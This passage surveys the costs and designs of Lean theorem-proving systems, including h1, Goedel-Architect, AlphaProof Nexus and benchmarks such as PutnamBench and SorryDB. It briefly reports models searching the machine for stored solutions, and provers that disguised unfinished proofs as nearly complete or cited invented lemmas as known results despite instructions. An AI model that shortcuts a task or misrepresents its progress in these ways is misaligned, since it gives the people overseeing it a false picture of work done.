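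In linear algebra, 360 times as much tree search added 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Switching to test-time training then added 11 points, and ten times as much training added another 11. Analysis followed a similar pattern. These results fit the idea that a fixed network runs out of useful tactics and that training supplies new ones. The table doesn't prove this, because it has no result for 50 TPU-days of tree search alone, which might also have raised the score.

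Geometry is the exception, with a lower rate at 50 TPU-days than at 12 TPU-hours. The drop may mean little, because the percentages at the two largest budgets are consistent with a group of about 20 problems, where one problem changes the rate by five points.

### Cheaper search using Lean's error messages

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports which line failed, why it failed, and what goal was open at that point. Whole-proof sampling discards this information, but two systems from 2026 use it to find more proofs for less money.

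*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds a tree search to small general models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, without any special training. It first samples five whole proofs from the model, which Lean checks in one batch. If all five fail, VERITAS keeps the steps before each error as a verified partial proof, which becomes a node in the tree. It then tries to finish or repair these partial proofs with a fixed list of tactics such as `omega`, which uses no tokens, before it calls the model again. The model receives the open goal, the rejected attempts and Lean's messages, and writes six different endings. Lean checks these together, and the cycle can repeat up to ten times.

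A complete run over MiniF2F's 244 test theorems cost $1.44 with Haiku, which proved 212 (86.9%), and $2.25 with Luna, which proved 202 (82.8%). Including failed attempts but not Lean's own compute, each proof cost 0.7 cents with Haiku and 1.1 cents with Luna.

Much of the saving comes from calling the model once for a set of complete endings instead of once per tactic. Acharya and colleagues built a comparison agent that proposed one tactic per call and ran it on the same theorems that the first five attempted proofs had failed to prove.

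| Search phase only | Further theorems proved | Calls to the model | Cost | Cost per further proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS, Haiku | 37 of 69 | 402 | $0.77 | 2.1 cents |
| One tactic per call, Haiku | 34 of 69 | 3,285 | $2.32 | 6.8 cents |
| VERITAS, Luna | 53 of 95 | 536 | $1.36 | 2.6 cents |
| One tactic per call, Luna | 44 of 95 | 4,893 | $3.47 | 7.9 cents |

VERITAS also needed fewer calls to Lean, 4.2 per theorem against 6.8 with Haiku, because each call checks a batch. Haiku's lead of three theorems over the comparison agent could be due to chance, but the difference in cost is large.

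The fixed tactics finished 12 of Haiku's 37 extra proofs and 25 of Luna's 53. Ten of Haiku's 12 and 17 of Luna's 25 came from rereading the original five attempts, before any new call to the model. Those attempts were almost right, but a sampler would have discarded them. Without the fixed tactics, Luna's search cost rose from $1.36 to $1.66. Haiku's fell from $0.77 to $0.73, because Haiku could write most of the missing steps itself at little expense. Automation therefore saves more money with a model that often misses small steps.

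Returns diminish here as well. With Haiku, the first round of new endings brought the total to 29 extra theorems for $0.24, or 0.8 cents each. The remaining rounds added eight more for $0.53, or nearly 7 cents each. VERITAS limits this spending by asking the model to estimate each theorem's chance of success and allowing only two rounds for those rated below 10%. Without the limit, Haiku's search cost 41% more and proved one more theorem.

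The cost is low partly because tokens are cheap. Both models cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, 1/80 of GPT-6.2 Astra's rates. The same number of tokens would cost about $115 on Astra, or 47 cents per theorem, though a stronger model might need fewer. MiniF2F is also an easy benchmark by current standards. On 55 combinatorics problems from the harder CombiBench, VERITAS with Haiku proved only 17, compared with 10 from five samples.

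In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) applied a similar idea to trained provers. They noticed that very different wrong proofs produce the same few error messages. On MiniF2F, three messages accounted for about half of the errors made by an 8-billion-parameter prover. They fine-tuned existing provers, including the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, to read a failed proof with its error messages and write a corrected one.

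For each attempt, the program picks at random from the theorem and all the failed proofs so far. If it picks the theorem, the prover starts afresh, and if it picks a failed proof, the prover tries to repair it. On average, about 6 of 256 attempts are fresh starts. For a repair, the program gives the prover only that failed proof and its errors, so the input stays at about 3,600 tokens however long the chain of repairs becomes.

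The researchers compared the two versions of the Goedel model on 660 PutnamBench problems, with 256 attempts at each.

| | Original, whole-proof sampling | Trained to repair, random tree |
|---|---|---|
| Problems proved | 41 (6.2%) | 104 (15.8%) |
| Output tokens | 925 million | 476 million |
| Input tokens | 54 million | 510 million |
| Cost at DeepSeek V4 Flash prices | $267 | $205 |
| Cost per proof, failures included | $6.50 | $1.97 |

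The total token count hardly changed. Repairing shifted about half of the tokens from output to input, which is cheaper, and found two and a half times as many proofs. The dollar figures are only a rough guide, since the Goedel model may cost more or less to run than DeepSeek V4 Flash. At Astra's prices, where output costs five times as much as input, the cost per proof falls by a factor of four instead of three. When a learned value estimate picked the proofs to repair, the number of proofs found rose to 110.

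A control experiment suggests that the gain came from the ability to repair proofs. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Goedel model on complete proofs only, it proved 44 problems instead of 41. Repair also helped little where fresh attempts already worked. On all of MiniF2F, with 64 attempts, the random tree proved 84.4%, the same as the original model, and the learned value estimate raised this to 86.9%. The researchers show that, under simplifying assumptions, repair beats fresh sampling only if a repair is more likely to succeed than a new proof. This tends to be true for hard theorems, where a fresh attempt almost never succeeds.

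Even then, most individual repairs fail. On the hardest MiniF2F theorems, about a fifth of the errors came from `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, and the prover fixed fewer than one in a thousand of them. Such an error often means that the step is false or needs an idea that the error message doesn't contain.

### Where trained provers stand in late 2026

The most capable trained prover with downloadable weights may be Leanstral 1.5, which the French company Mistral AI released in July 2026. It has 119 billion parameters but uses about 6.5 billion for each token, which keeps the compute per token low. Mistral trained it to submit proofs, read Lean's feedback and revise, and to edit files and run commands. It therefore combines a trained prover with the kind of loop that other developers build around general models.

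Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports that its model proves all of MiniF2F and 587 of PutnamBench's 672 problems (87%), at about $4 per problem. If that figure is an average over every problem tried, each proof cost about $4.60, including the cost of failures. Mistral estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5, which proved 580, cost at least $300 per problem. That estimate seems to assume that Seed-Prover used its full allowance of 10 days on an H20 chip for every problem. Searches that succeeded early would have cost less, so the real gap is probably smaller.

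Leanstral proves many more problems when each attempt may run longer. Mistral gave it eight attempts per problem and raised the token limit per attempt. Leanstral proved 44 problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens, 244 with 200,000, 493 with 1 million and 587 with 4 million. Its context window holds only 256,000 tokens, according to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, so in long attempts it has to summarise its progress and continue from the summary. If only unproved problems get the higher limit, each further proof takes on average at most about 4 million extra tokens when the limit rises to 200,000, 11 million when it rises to 1 million, and 46 million when it rises to 4 million.

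These costs rise more slowly than DeepSeek-Prover-V2's did. Leanstral proved 73% of PutnamBench with eight attempts per problem of up to 1 million tokens each, or at most 8 million tokens per problem. DeepSeek's prover proved 7% with 1,024 separate attempts per problem, which would total about 7 million tokens if they were as long as its attempts on MiniF2F. Fifteen months of improvements in training explain some of the difference. Leanstral also uses its tokens to correct and extend a proof, whereas DeepSeek's prover started over on each attempt.

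Repeated attempts still bring diminishing returns. Mistral AI published costs and scores for the first Leanstral (March 2026) on FLTEval. This benchmark is built from real contributions to a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One attempt at each task cost $18 in total and scored 21.9. Eight attempts cost $145 and scored 31.0, and sixteen cost $290 and scored 31.9. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 in one attempt, for $1,650. Leanstral 1.5 scored 43.2 in eight attempts, at about a seventh of Opus's cost.

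General models have since done better on research mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* compares several systems on 100 statements that mathematicians consider settled. Half are research results, and most of the others are small test lemmas. At least four of the statements are unprovable as written.

| System | Proved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 1,000 search steps | 43.1% | about $0.11 |
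| AlphaProof, 16,000 search steps | 48.7% | about $1.74 |
| Leanstral 1.5 with tools | 38% | not published |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with tools | 59% | not published |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with tools | 62% | not published |
| AlphaProof Nexus, development version | 66% | up to $100 |
| Claude Opus 5 with tools | 68% | not published |

All three general models with tools beat both trained provers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. AlphaProof remains attractive for its price, about 25 cents per proof at 1,000 steps, including failed attempts. The larger budget raises the average to $3.58, with each additional proof costing about $18. These runs used only tree search, so they don't show what test-time training would add.

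Developers now often use trained provers as components of larger systems. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro plans a proof and AlphaProof works on some of the subgoals. Together they proved 66% of the benchmark's statements, while Gemini proved 22% in a single unaided attempt. The benchmark has no result for Gemini with Lean but without AlphaProof, so AlphaProof's own contribution is unclear. Google DeepMind also runs AlphaProof on new statements submitted to the benchmark, because a surprisingly easy proof or disproof often exposes a mistake in the formalisation. Leanstral 1.5 is part of *Magenta* (2026), which checks a language model's solutions to competition problems. One model solves the problem in prose, another translates the solution into Lean, and Leanstral writes the proof.

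## General language models working in a loop with Lean

The general models that now beat trained provers on research mathematics have no search program like AlphaProof's, so the harness has to keep them working after a failure and limit how much text they read and write. Running the same model on the same theorems can cost several times as much with one harness as with another.

### The h1 loop

Moalla and colleagues built h1 at Meta and published their results in October 2026. With GPT-5.5, h1 proves 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems at an average of $9.17 per problem tried. A search goes like this:

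1. The model receives a Lean file that contains the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The model edits the file. Lean compiles each edit and returns any errors and open goals. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code in a scratch session.
3. The model submits the file. If it hasn't done so after a set number of turns (replies from the model), h1 makes it submit.
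4. SafeVerify validates the file. If the proof passes, the search ends.
5. If the proof fails, a separate call to a language model, the reflection step, compresses the transcript into a summary of what has compiled, what went wrong and which lemmas were useful.
6. The model starts the next round with the current file, the validator's feedback and the summary, but without the old transcript.

The loop repeats until a proof passes or the search reaches its cost cap. h1 has no built-in strategy, so the model chooses whether to plan, split the theorem into lemmas or change its approach.

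AxProverBase is an earlier and even simpler loop (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026, *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*). One model writes a complete proof, Lean compiles it, and a second model checks that the theorem is unchanged. After a failure, the first model updates a page of notes and writes the whole proof again. It can make one round of searches before each new version.

Requena and colleagues added the parts one at a time to find out which mattered, using Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems. Lean's feedback helped most, followed by memory and then search tools. Showing the model the notes instead of its last five attempts in full led to 7% more proofs at a 20% lower total cost.

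### Where the money goes

Moalla and colleagues ran both harnesses on the same 100 problems with Gemini 3 Flash and a cap of $20 per problem. h1 solved 69 and spent an average of $9.00 per problem tried, while AxProverBase solved 18 and spent an average of $17.39. Counting failed attempts but not Lean's own compute, each proof cost about $13 with h1 and $97 with AxProverBase. Output made up 34% of h1's bill and 89% of AxProverBase's.

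The 51 problems that only h1 solved show where the difference comes from. The costs in the table are the average token counts per problem multiplied by Gemini 3 Flash's prices, which are $0.50 per million tokens for uncached input, $0.05 for cached input and $3.00 for output.

| Average per problem | AxProverBase | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.97 million tokens, $17.91 | 0.63 million tokens, $1.88 |
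| Uncached input | 4.24 million tokens, $2.12 | 4.90 million tokens, $2.45 |
| Cached input | almost none | 18.2 million tokens, $0.91 |
| Total | $20.03 | $5.25 |

h1 read more than five times as much text as AxProverBase but wrote only about a tenth as much. The two harnesses called the model about equally often, 275 times per problem in h1 and 287 in AxProverBase. In h1, however, a call usually changes a few lines of the file, while in AxProverBase it produces a new version of the whole proof. h1 also keeps adding to the same transcript within a round, so the provider can serve most of it from the cache. Without a cache, h1's input would have cost $11.57 per problem instead of $3.36.

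This trade saves money because output costs 60 times as much as cached input for Gemini 3 Flash and 100 times as much for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The two harnesses can differ widely in cost and outcome on the same problem. h1 solved one problem from the 1972 Putnam competition for $0.15, with 20 edits, three scratch tests and one submission. AxProverBase spent $20.01 on it and compiled 287 versions without finding a proof. Of these, 175 failed because the model tried to import a library file that doesn't exist, and 84 had syntax errors.

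Bad imports, which h1 avoids by loading all of Mathlib in advance, caused 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations with Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.6% with Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.5, the two harnesses' solve rates were also much closer, as h1 solved 61 of the 100 problems under the $20 cap and AxProverBase solved 54.7% of the full benchmark. The gap between the harnesses with Gemini therefore exaggerates how much the basic design matters.

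In h1, having the model reason less raised the cost, even though output tokens are the most expensive item on the price list. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99 of 100 problems at an average of $5.34 per problem attempted, or $5.39 per proof. With low effort, it solved 89 of the same problems at an average of $20.63 per problem attempted, or $23.18 per proof. The model wrote more before each edit with high effort but needed far fewer compilations, which saved money because each extra turn means paying to reread the transcript.

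### When to start a fresh context

A harness can let the transcript grow or replace it with a summary. Frequent resets waste the cache, because the new context is billed at full price, and they discard details the model may still need. Moalla and colleagues varied the number of turns between reflections, capping spending at $20 per problem on the PutnamBench sample and $50 per problem on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams.

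| Turns between reflections | PutnamBench sample, Gemini 3 Flash | FATE-X, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 solved | 39 solved |
| 10 | 72 solved | 65 solved |
| 200 | 60 solved | 52 solved |

With a reflection after every turn, almost none of the input came from the cache, and each solved problem cost about twice as much as with a reflection every ten turns. With a reflection every 200 turns, 86% of the input came from the cache, but h1 solved fewer problems than with one every ten.

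Moalla and colleagues link the drop to "context rot", the tendency of language models to use information less well as their input gets longer. A long transcript of failed proofs also contains many false leads. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

Cost may also contribute, since rereading grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 40.2 million tokens over 200 turns in one context, but 10.2 million, plus the summaries, over four contexts of 50 turns. At Gemini 3 Flash's prices, rereading the cached part costs $1.99 in the long context and $0.49 in the four shorter ones. Under a fixed spending cap, the difference could pay for more attempts at the proof.

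When Moalla and colleagues removed the reflection step, which writes the summaries, from h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the number of PutnamBench problems solved fell from 598 to 554, and the average cost per problem tried rose from $1.08 to $1.96. A cheaper version of the step did not save money in a test with Gemini 3 Flash. It saw only the final attempt instead of the whole transcript, which cut its input cost from $0.91 to $0.04 per problem, but the model then needed about 12% more calls to find its proofs, and the average total cost rose from $9.00 to $9.17.

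### Search tools and persistence

Without its search tools, scratch session and language server (which reports goals and definitions), h1 solved 49 problems instead of 69 on the PutnamBench sample and 49 instead of 63 on FATE-X. Adding back the scratch session or any one search tool recovered most of the loss. Removing a single tool from the full set reduced the number solved by at most four.

The harness also has to keep the model from stopping too soon. Moalla and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Running Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code solved 63 FATE-X problems with its own tools and 73 with h1's Lean tools, while h1 solved 83 with the same model. Across FATE-X and the PutnamBench sample, h1 solved 30 problems on which Claude Code, using its own tools, stopped normally without an accepted proof. In 28 of them, Claude Code left a file that SafeVerify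 rejected. h1 would have sent the rejection back to the model and started another round.

Retrying helps only if the model changes something between attempts. On one FATE-X problem, Claude Code with the Lean tools submitted the same unchanged file 170 times. In h1, the model edited the file after each of 17 setbacks and then succeeded.

Carrying over too little between rounds is expensive. Humanfia, another simple loop, opens a new session each round and keeps only the proof file and a reviewer's comments. With GPT-5.5 it solved 670 PutnamBench problems, the same number as h1, but its average cost per problem was $44.60, nearly five times h1's.

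### Planning the lemmas in advance

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a blueprint, a plan that lists the definitions and lemmas leading to the theorem and states which lemmas each proof may use. Separate provers then work on the lemmas in parallel. Each prover receives only its own lemma and the results that lemma depends on, which keeps its input short.

If a prover fails, it reports either that the lemma seems false or that the proof is too hard. Another model then revises the blueprint, for example by adding a missing assumption or splitting a hard lemma into easier ones. The system keeps existing proofs, so the money spent on them isn't lost.

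In 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, a prover disproved at least one lemma in the plan. For example, one plan included a lemma that doubling a number adds a zero at the end of its list of binary digits. Lean's library lists the digits in reverse order, so the zero goes at the beginning. The prover found that the lemma fails for 5, and the next plan corrected it and the other lemmas that relied on it.

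Goedel-Architect cost $0.44 per problem tried on PutnamBench, compared with $12.60 for AxProverBase and about $244 for Hilbert, an earlier system that repeatedly splits goals into smaller ones. Much of this gap comes from the models. Goedel-Architect used DeepSeek V4 Flash, AxProverBase used Claude Opus 4.5 and Hilbert used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus's output costs 89 times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Chung and colleagues therefore also ran Hilbert's method with DeepSeek V4 Flash. It solved 83.6% of MiniF2F, compared with 99.2% for Goedel-Architect, so the blueprint improves on that earlier workflow.

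h1 is a harder test. The next table compares it with Goedel-Architect on PutnamBench, with DeepSeek V4 Flash doing the proving in both. The costs include failed attempts but not Lean's compute.

| System | Solved | Average per problem tried | All-in cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, one attempt | 508 | $0.44 | $0.58 |
| h1, stopped at the same score | 508 | $0.46 | $0.61 |
| Goedel-Architect, up to four attempts, with prose proofs as guides | 597 | $1.47 | $1.65 |
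| h1, one full attempt | 598 | $1.08 | $1.21 |

h1 and Goedel-Architect cost about the same up to 508 problems, and h1 was about a quarter cheaper at the higher score, though that difference is uncertain. Moalla and colleagues ran DeepSeek on their own machines, which didn't record cache use, so they estimated from the transcripts that 92% of the input would have come from a cache. If the true figure were 80%, h1's input would cost more than twice as much. Goedel-Architect's costs come from its developers, and its cache use is unknown. With stronger models, Goedel-Architect was cheaper. It solved 642 problems at an average of $5.80 using Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone needed $6.32 to reach the same number.

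In Goedel-Architect's first run, 64% of the total cost went to the quarter of the benchmark it did not solve. The average cost was $1.14 per unsolved problem and $0.21 per solved one.

For comparison, Chung and colleagues tested a simpler method, the 32-attempt baseline with which DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 54.5% of a PutnamBench sample. It used up to about 100 million tokens on the hardest problems and needed several times as many tokens as Goedel-Architect to reach a similar score. Each attempt started without any record of the earlier ones. h1 scored much higher with the same model, which suggests that the baseline was weak, more because its attempts didn't build on earlier ones than because it lacked a plan.

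### Are simple loops enough?

Moalla and colleagues conclude that developers should try a strong model in an efficient simple loop before they design a workflow around it. They call this a case of the "bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing eventually overtake methods built on human expertise. Strong models can already plan a proof, break it into lemmas and change their approach when Lean rejects a step. Developers who build a fixed workflow make these choices in advance and may have to redesign it when a better model arrives, while a simple loop benefits immediately.

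They found two exceptions among the 707 problems on which they compared h1 with specialised workflows. A workflow solved each of these, but h1 did not when using the same model or its direct successor. One is an open Erdős problem on which all 16 of h1's attempts ended in Lean timeouts. The other is a group theory theorem from FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. MerLean, which splits theorems recursively, proved it with Claude Opus 4.7 in a little over three hours, using a 32-part plan. Eleven h1 attempts with the same model failed and cost $6,000 in total. h1 later proved the theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

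On FormalQualBench as a whole, MerLean with Opus 4.7 proved ten theorems at an average of $118.35 each, and h1 with the same model proved nine at an average of $43.92. Both averages exclude the cost of failures. MerLean cost more per proved theorem on average, but it was much better value for the group theory theorem.

Workflows may also be faster. Numina-Lean-Agent, which combines three models and adds a team of subagents for the hardest problem, solved the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in 3,889 minutes of total running time, while h1 with GPT-5.2 took 9,636 minutes. The h1 run cost $565 in total, but Numina's developers reported only a cap of $1,800, so it isn't clear which system cost less.

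Specialised tools can save money too. *IneqAgent* (2026) adds symbolic computation to a language model that proves inequalities. On 186 problems, it had a lower average cost per success than the other methods with each of the four models tested. The figures exclude the computing used by the symbolic solver, so the full saving is smaller. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026) keep a lemma-based workflow but train a controller to decide when to continue and when to restart with a new plan. On a subset of PutnamBench, the controller cut costs by an average of 28.9% compared with a fixed schedule, without solving fewer problems.

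h1 itself depends on careful human design. Its instructions run to several pages. They tell the model not to give up because a problem is open, and not to search the computer for a stored solution, which models had tried to do. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that human effort is currently best spent on the model's interface with Lean. h1 also works on a single file, so its results say little about large projects in which many agents have to share definitions and lemmas.

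Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Numina Fuse*, describe a system they built in which a lead agent gives work to writers, reviewers and provers under human supervision. A team used it for much of a Lean proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. As models improved, the developers removed rules that existed only to keep tasks short. In the project's last two weeks, one researcher stopped using the system and finished the remaining proofs by directing Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. This supports the case for simpler harnesses, although the project didn't compare the two approaches side by side.

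### Choosing a model for the loop

In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash was better value than GPT-5.5 for most of PutnamBench, but GPT-5.5 was needed for the last tenth. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 89% of the benchmark at an average of $1.08 per problem tried. GPT-5.5 had solved 87.5% when its average reached $5.28 and 99.7% when it reached $9.17.

Trained provers can also work in the loop. On the 100-problem PutnamBench sample, Leanstral 1.5 in h1 was the cheapest way to reach any score up to 72, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheaper for higher scores. Leanstral's costs are estimates based on the price of a similar Mistral model.

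Asher and colleagues found even larger differences on easier work. They tested seven general models on 52 lemmas from four finished Lean projects. Each model had one attempt per lemma, with a limit of 80 turns and 30 minutes. The costs below include failed attempts.

| Model | Solved | All-in cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | $0.04 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | 52 | $0.08 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 51 | $0.16 |
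| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 | $0.22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49 | $0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | $0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | $0.53 |

Asher and colleagues warn that a single run isn't enough to rank models whose scores are this close. But the models' costs differ thirteenfold, so the team's system uses cheap models for proof search and a stronger one to coordinate the project. The lemmas were fairly easy, and three-quarters of the original proofs were at most 15 lines long.

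### Independent attempts or corrections

Lean's feedback doesn't help every model on every kind of theorem. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, June 2026) compared two ways of using 14 models on 50 problems from MiniF2F and 50 from miniCTX, whose theorems depend on definitions and lemmas from real Lean files. In one test, each model wrote 32 independent proofs for each problem. In the other, it wrote one proof and had up to 31 chances to correct it, each time seeing only its latest version and Lean's errors.

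On MiniF2F, correction raised the share of problems solved by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and 11 of the 14 models improved. On miniCTX, it lowered the share by an average of 1.4 points. Seven models improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 22 points and Gemini 3 Flash lost 24.

The differences for individual models are uncertain, because each correction test ran only once and one problem is worth two points. The gains for the two Goedel provers are probably overstated. Their independent attempts showed no improvement from the first to the 32nd, apparently because the setting that adds randomness didn't take effect.

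Klingner and colleagues suspect that the long definitions and error messages in miniCTX overwhelm some models. It may also matter that the model sees only its last attempt, because it can then return to an idea that failed three versions earlier or keep repairing a proof that will never work. Requena and colleagues observed such repetition when AxProverBase could refer only to its latest attempt, and it became less of a problem once the model kept notes. When attempts are independent, a bad start in one doesn't affect the others.

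The same study contains some of the lowest published costs. Its abstract gives an average of under $0.01 per correct proof for two open models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, but the main text gives about $0.01 per attempt. The lower figure could be the average cost of successful attempts alone, if they were shorter than failed ones, but it can't include the cost of failed attempts unless nearly every attempt succeeded. At $0.01 per attempt, all 32 attempts at a theorem would cost about $0.32.

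### Unfinished proofs from real projects

Competition problems are self-contained, while most people who use Lean work in projects with their own definitions and half-finished arguments. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collects places where the developers of 78 public Lean projects wrote `sorry` to leave a proof for later. Its test set contains 1,000 of these gaps as of January 2026. Some come from textbooks and courses, and others from research mathematics or software verification. One is a missing proof that a routine used in cryptography multiplies two numbers correctly.

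Letson and colleagues report the total cost of each run, excluding Lean's compute. Dividing that total by the number of gaps filled gives a cost per proof that includes failed attempts. The figures for the two trained provers are upper limits, based on the cost of running the models on rented hardware.

| Method and model | Gaps filled | Total cost | All-in cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **32 independent attempts** | | | |
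| Qwen 3 | 81 | $171 | $2.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 132 | $313 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 154 | $1,101 | $7.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | $1,989 | $9.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 205 | $5,614 | $27.39 |
| Kimina Prover 8B (trained) | 77 | up to $482 | up to $6.26 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B (trained) | 113 | up to $1,227 | up to $10.86 |
| **Up to 16 rounds with Lean's feedback** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 271 | $1,891 | $6.98 |
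| Gemini 3 Flash | 279 | $792 | $2.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with library search | 303 | $967 | $3.19 |

Gemini 3 Flash gives the clearest comparison because it was tested with both methods. With feedback, it filled 74 more gaps at less than half the cost. Adding library search produced 24 more proofs for another $176, or about $7.30 each. Claude Opus 4.5 also filled many more gaps with feedback, but its cost per proof hardly changed.

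GPT-5.2 looks cheap among the independent samplers mainly because it generated few output tokens. If it made all 32 attempts at every gap, it averaged about 260 output tokens per attempt, compared with about 20,000 for Gemini 3 Flash. With its longer outputs, Gemini filled about 50% more gaps than GPT-5.2 but cost more than six times as much in total.

The trained provers did poorly. With 32 attempts each, Goedel-Prover-V2 filled fewer gaps than any general model except Qwen 3, and Kimina filled fewer than any of them. Their developers trained both mainly on competition problems and older versions of Lean, and to prove whole theorems rather than fill gaps in someone else's argument. Neither received Lean's feedback in this test, which partly explains why they did so much worse than the general models working in a loop with Lean. Leanstral 1.5, a newer trained prover that can use that feedback,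 might do much better.

A fixed list of Lean tactics filled 84 of the gaps without a language model. That is more than Kimina or Qwen 3 filled, and it includes a few that no model filled. Trying the tactics first would therefore reduce the number of tokens any of these methods uses. All the methods together filled 357 gaps. Nobody knows how many of the other 643 have a proof, since a developer may have left a `sorry` under a false statement.

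## Failed attempts and how a search budget is divided

A search stops when it finds a proof, but a failed search usually runs until it reaches its cost cap, so failures account for most of the spending on hard problems. In the FormalQualBench runs by Moalla and colleagues, h1's failed attempts at one group theory theorem cost $6,000, about 15 times the total cost of the nine theorems it proved with the same model.

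The last few problems of a benchmark can cost almost as much as all the rest. Running h1 with GPT-5.5 on PutnamBench cost about $6,160 and solved 670 of the 672 problems, at $9.20 per proof. The researchers then made eight more attempts at each of the other two problems. Seven attempts succeeded on one problem, and only one attempt succeeded on the other. Even if every attempt had stopped once the cheapest successful one finished, the two proofs would have added $5,839, or about $2,900 each. PutnamBench's maintainers had by then corrected the statement of the problem that h1 proved seven times. The error may explain the earlier failure, in which case a larger budget for the original statement might only have added to the cost.

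### Paying to find the solvable problems

Competition problems all have solutions, but nobody knows in advance which open research problems a prover can solve. Tsoukalas and colleagues faced this uncertainty with AlphaProof Nexus, which they built in four versions:

- Agent A is a simple loop. Several copies of a prover work on the same theorem and share nothing. Each copy works much like h1, in a series of conversations called episodes. In each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the Lean file and leaves a comment on what it learned for the next.
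- Agent B is the same loop with AlphaProof as a tool. The model can ask AlphaProof to prove or disprove individual subgoals.
- Agent C lets the copies share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can't grade an unfinished proof, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks up to seven at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The program turns these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. It usually continues from a highly rated proof, but gives a bonus to proofs it has seldom tried.
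- Agent D combines the shared pool with AlphaProof. It also stores AlphaProof's results, so that it doesn't pay twice for the same subgoal.

The researchers ran agent D on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. These were all the ones that had a Lean statement in the Formal Conjectures collection at the time. They stopped each search after 3,000 episodes if it had found no proof. An episode could include up to 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof, which typically got 400 search steps per subgoal. Agent D solved nine of the problems, two of which had been open for 56 years.

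Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem. They acknowledge that this excludes the search for tractable problems, and they don't report what that search cost. If each of the 353 problems had cost an assumed $300, the total would be $105,900, or about $11,800 per solved problem. But $300 is probably too low for the failures, which ran to the 3,000-episode limit. If each failure had cost $1,000 instead, the figure would be about $38,500 per solved problem. The estimate depends mostly on the cost of a failure, because there were 38 failures for every success.

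The researchers later ran the other three agents on the nine solved problems, and agent A, the simplest, also solved all nine. On two of the six problems that the paper compares in detail, agent D cost between a fifth and a half as much as the simpler agents, but on the other four it cost about twice as much. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and neither did agent A with smaller, cheaper Gemini models. The comparison covers only problems that agent D had already solved, so it doesn't show whether agent A would have solved any of the other 344.

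The failed searches often looked more promising than they were. In a sample of them, the highest-rated unfinished proofs frequently put the whole difficulty of the problem into one lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. The model did this despite instructions not to. Other proofs relied on lemmas that the model had invented but described as known results. Such proofs can seem one step from completion, so it is hard to judge whether more compute will help.

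Agent D also tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences. Gemini translated the conjectures into Lean, and the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms. It proved 44 of the conjectures.

In August 2026, Epoch AI researcher Adamczewski gave the same 492 conjectures to general language models (*OEIS OPEN*, 2026). Each model ran in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining budget. It could prove or disprove a conjecture, and each attempt was capped at $50. The estimates in the last column of the table assume that every failed attempt spent the full $50.

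| Model | Conjectures resolved | Cost per success | All-in cost per proof, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 (30%) | $10 | $127 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 | $148 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 | $186 |

The paper doesn't give the total spent on failed attempts. Most of them probably cost close to $50, since the spending cap usually ended them, though a few may have reached a 72-hour time limit first. If so, failures made up more than 90% of the cost with every model. GPT-5.5 had the lowest cost per successful attempt, but when failures are included, Opus 4.8 probably had the lowest cost per proof because it failed less often.

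The Nexus team told Adamczewski that its proofs of OEIS conjectures had cost roughly $10 each on average. The team had about ten failures for every proof, so if a failure had cost even $1 on average, the cost per proof including failures would have been about $20.

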